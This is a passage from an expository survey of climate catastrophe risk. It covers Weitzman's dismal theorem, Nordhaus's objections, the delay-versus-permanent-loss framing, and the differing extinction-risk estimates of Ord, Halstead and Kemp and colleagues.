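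To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a floor below which consumption can't fall. The floor depends on λ, the consumption society would give up per unit of reduction in the probability of its own destruction. With η = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ). If λ is 100 times yearly consumption, roughly the value studies put on one person's life, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption, and an extra unit there is worth about 10,000 times as much as one today. If λ is 1,000 times yearly consumption, the floor is about 0.1%, and an extra unit there is worth about a million times as much. In Weitzman's theorem, the value of a sure unit of future consumption grows without limit as λ does. Any particular floor gives a finite answer, but that answer depends heavily on λ, which nobody can measure.

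From 22 studies, Weitzman roughly estimated a 5% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 7 °C. He then added 0.067 to the loop gain to represent carbon from thawing permafrost and other natural stores, which raised the 5% level to 11.5 °C. The IPCC's newer 5% level is 5 °C, and the same addition raises it only to 6.9 °C. The newer estimate makes extreme warming less likely, but the theorem depends on the shape of the tail, not on these figures.

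### How strong is the theorem?

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that Weitzman's basic welfare function has absurd policy implications. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance that it would hit the Earth. Nordhaus also argues that climate sensitivity has an upper limit. Antarctic ice records of temperature and carbon dioxide over the past 400,000 years suggest a limit of about 12 °C, and Costello and co-authors show that such a limit keeps the expected loss finite.

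Weitzman anticipated both points. A floor or a limit replaces infinity with a finite number, but that number may be enormous and may depend on exactly where the modeller puts the limit. Even with a maximum temperature, the economic damage at that temperature is unknown.

Nordhaus also used data on output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 to measure how quickly falls in output become rarer as they get larger. If the chance that consumption drops below a share c of its former level is proportional to c^k, the expected loss is infinite only when η is at least k + 1. He estimated k at 4.2 for falls of more than 15% and 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. Even with the lower estimate, η would have to be at least 3.4, well above the usual value of about 2.

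But Weitzman's theorem concerns the value of an extra unit of consumption, which becomes infinite when η reaches k. Nordhaus applies the threshold k + 1 here too, which appears to be a mistake. Since k is estimated at 2.4 with a standard error of 0.75, an η of 2 is uncomfortably close to it. National disasters are also an imperfect guide to a global one, because a country in crisis can get help from outside.

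Another objection is that the theorem does not include policy. An expected loss can be infinite even if nothing people do would change it, in which case it gives no reason to prefer one policy over another. A policy analysis of a climate threshold therefore needs to estimate how much emission cuts would reduce the chance of the worst outcomes.

Nordhaus accepts that unlikely outcomes can strongly affect the best policy even when the expected loss is finite. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, finds that around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change comes from outcomes with a probability of 5% or less. A model that uses only average warming is therefore misleading, even if the expected loss is finite.

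### Delay, a lower level or a change of direction

Catastrophes of similar size can have very different long-run effects. Suppose that humanity could last a million years and that living standards would stop rising after a few centuries. If every year counts equally, the losses are:

| Outcome | Example | Loss, in years at the highest living standard |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Living standards reach their peak 50 years late | 50 |
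| Lasting lower level | The peak is 10% lower for ever | About 100,000 |
| Permanent change of direction | People die out within a few centuries | Almost 1 million |

A one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction therefore means an expected loss of about 1,000 years, twenty times the loss from a guaranteed 50-year delay. Discounting changes this comparison because, with δ at 1%, welfare 1,000 years from now has only 0.005% of the weight of welfare today.

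DICE can represent a delay, because a period of high damage reduces investment and the economy catches up after the world cools. DSICE can also represent a lasting lower level, because its loss from tipping is permanent. Growth damages, in which a hot year makes later years poorer too, come closer to representing a change of direction.

None of these versions can represent extinction or population collapse, because the modeller fixes the population path in advance. Even if tipping destroyed 99% of output, the model's population would not change. Some world-system models let the population die out, as in Nitzbon and colleagues' desert state, but they are too simple to be used to estimate how likely that is.

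### Ord's one in a thousand

The philosopher Toby Ord calls a catastrophe existential if it causes extinction or otherwise permanently destroys humanity's potential. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the existential risk from climate change at about 1 in 1,000 over the next 100 years, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books that he had expected to rule out a runaway greenhouse effect like the one on Venus, but found good papers arguing against it and no conclusive proof.

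In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk published about four years after his book *The Precipice*, Ord says that the risk from climate change has fallen. Much of that risk came from the possibility of very high emissions or an unusually sensitive climate. Emissions now appear to be heading between the lower two of the four pathways that climate scientists had used. The IPCC has also narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity from 1.5–4.5 °C to 2.5–4 °C, with a 95% chance that it is below 5 °C. Ord distinguishes the two changes because climate action helped lower emissions, while the new range only shows that the danger was smaller than people had feared.

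### Halstead's lower estimates

Halstead built several models of direct extinction risk and struggled to get the estimated risk above 1 in 100,000 over all time. He argues that a runaway greenhouse effect would need at least 3,000 ppm of carbon dioxide, and that people can recover only 1 to 3 trillion tons of carbon from fossil fuels. Even if all 3 trillion tons stayed in the air, carbon dioxide would reach only about 1,830 ppm. The Earth has also been 17 °C warmer several times without losing all life.

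That limit doesn't rule out the loss of low clouds, which occurs at about 1,200 ppm in one model. Halstead considers this one of the most worrying tipping points, along with the collapse of the AMOC and of the West Antarctic ice sheet. He thinks losing the clouds could plausibly kill hundreds of millions of people and leave the world very hot for millennia. That would make it harder to rebuild after a pandemic or a nuclear war. But he sees no plausible path to 1,200 ppm, because he expects current policies to lead to about 2.7 °C of warming, with a 5% chance of 4 °C.

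Halstead examined whether ecosystem damage could cause civilisational collapse by destroying global agriculture, and judged the risk minimal. He expects food supplies and average incomes to keep growing even at 4 °C. His main concern is that crop failures could cause civil conflict, which could spread to a war between major powers. His best guess for the indirect existential risk is about 1 in 100,000, and he struggles to construct an estimate above 1 in 1,000. He admits that almost no research exists on many of the steps in this estimate, so the gap between his figure and Ord's is mostly a difference in judgement.

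### Kemp and co-authors on collapse and recovery

Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, give no overall probability. They argue that scientists have studied the worst cases too little to estimate one, and give four reasons for concern:

- Climate change contributed to the collapse of some past societies and to all five great mass extinctions.
- It could trigger other disasters, such as wars and epidemics.
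- Many smaller shocks could combine and make food, finance and government fail together.
- It could stop people from recovering after another catastrophe. Kemp and colleagues call this a latent risk, because it stays hidden until something else goes wrong.

By one estimate, about 2 billion people could live in places with an average yearly temperature above 29 °C by 2070, compared with 30 million today. In the four main maize-growing regions, the yearly chance of losing more than 10% of production rises from 7% at 2 °C of warming to 86% at 4 °C. These figures support the concern about famine and instability, but they don't show that a bad harvest would lead to permanent collapse.

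Kemp and colleagues define a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population together with severe disruption of vital systems such as food. Such a catastrophe could be only a delay if people rebuilt within a few centuries, but it would become a lasting loss if a hotter climate prevented them from rebuilding. Halstead accepts that climate change would make recovery harder, so the dispute is mainly about how likely such a catastrophe is and how much harder recovery would become.

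### The dispute over plausible warming

The projection of 2 billion people in extreme heat relies on a high-emissions scenario. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, consider that scenario implausible because it assumes heavy coal use and no climate policy. In their more plausible high-end scenario, warming reaches 2.1 to 3.5 °C by 2100 and reduces world output by about 2 to 15%. Income per person still more than doubles in most countries. Burgess and colleagues also warn that exaggerated fears can lead to harmful policies, as when fears of overpopulation led governments to adopt forced sterilisation.

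In their reply, Kemp and colleagues agree that such high emissions look unlikely. But they argue that strong feedbacks, or emissions that continue for longer, could still produce the same temperatures, and that less warming could be catastrophic if societies are fragile. They list five places where things could go wrong: emissions, the climate's response, its impacts, the fragility of societies and the way people react. If each has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe somewhere is

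1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

The 99% is only an illustration, and 99.9% would give a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. The calculation also assumes that one failure is enough to cause catastrophe, but high emissions may do so only if the climate also responds strongly and societies cope badly. If all five had to fail independently, the chance at 99% would be 1 in 10 billion. The real risk probably lies between these extremes, because failures can reinforce one another.

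The income projections also can't show that a collapse is unlikely, because the models behind them leave out mass deaths and failures that spread from one system to another.
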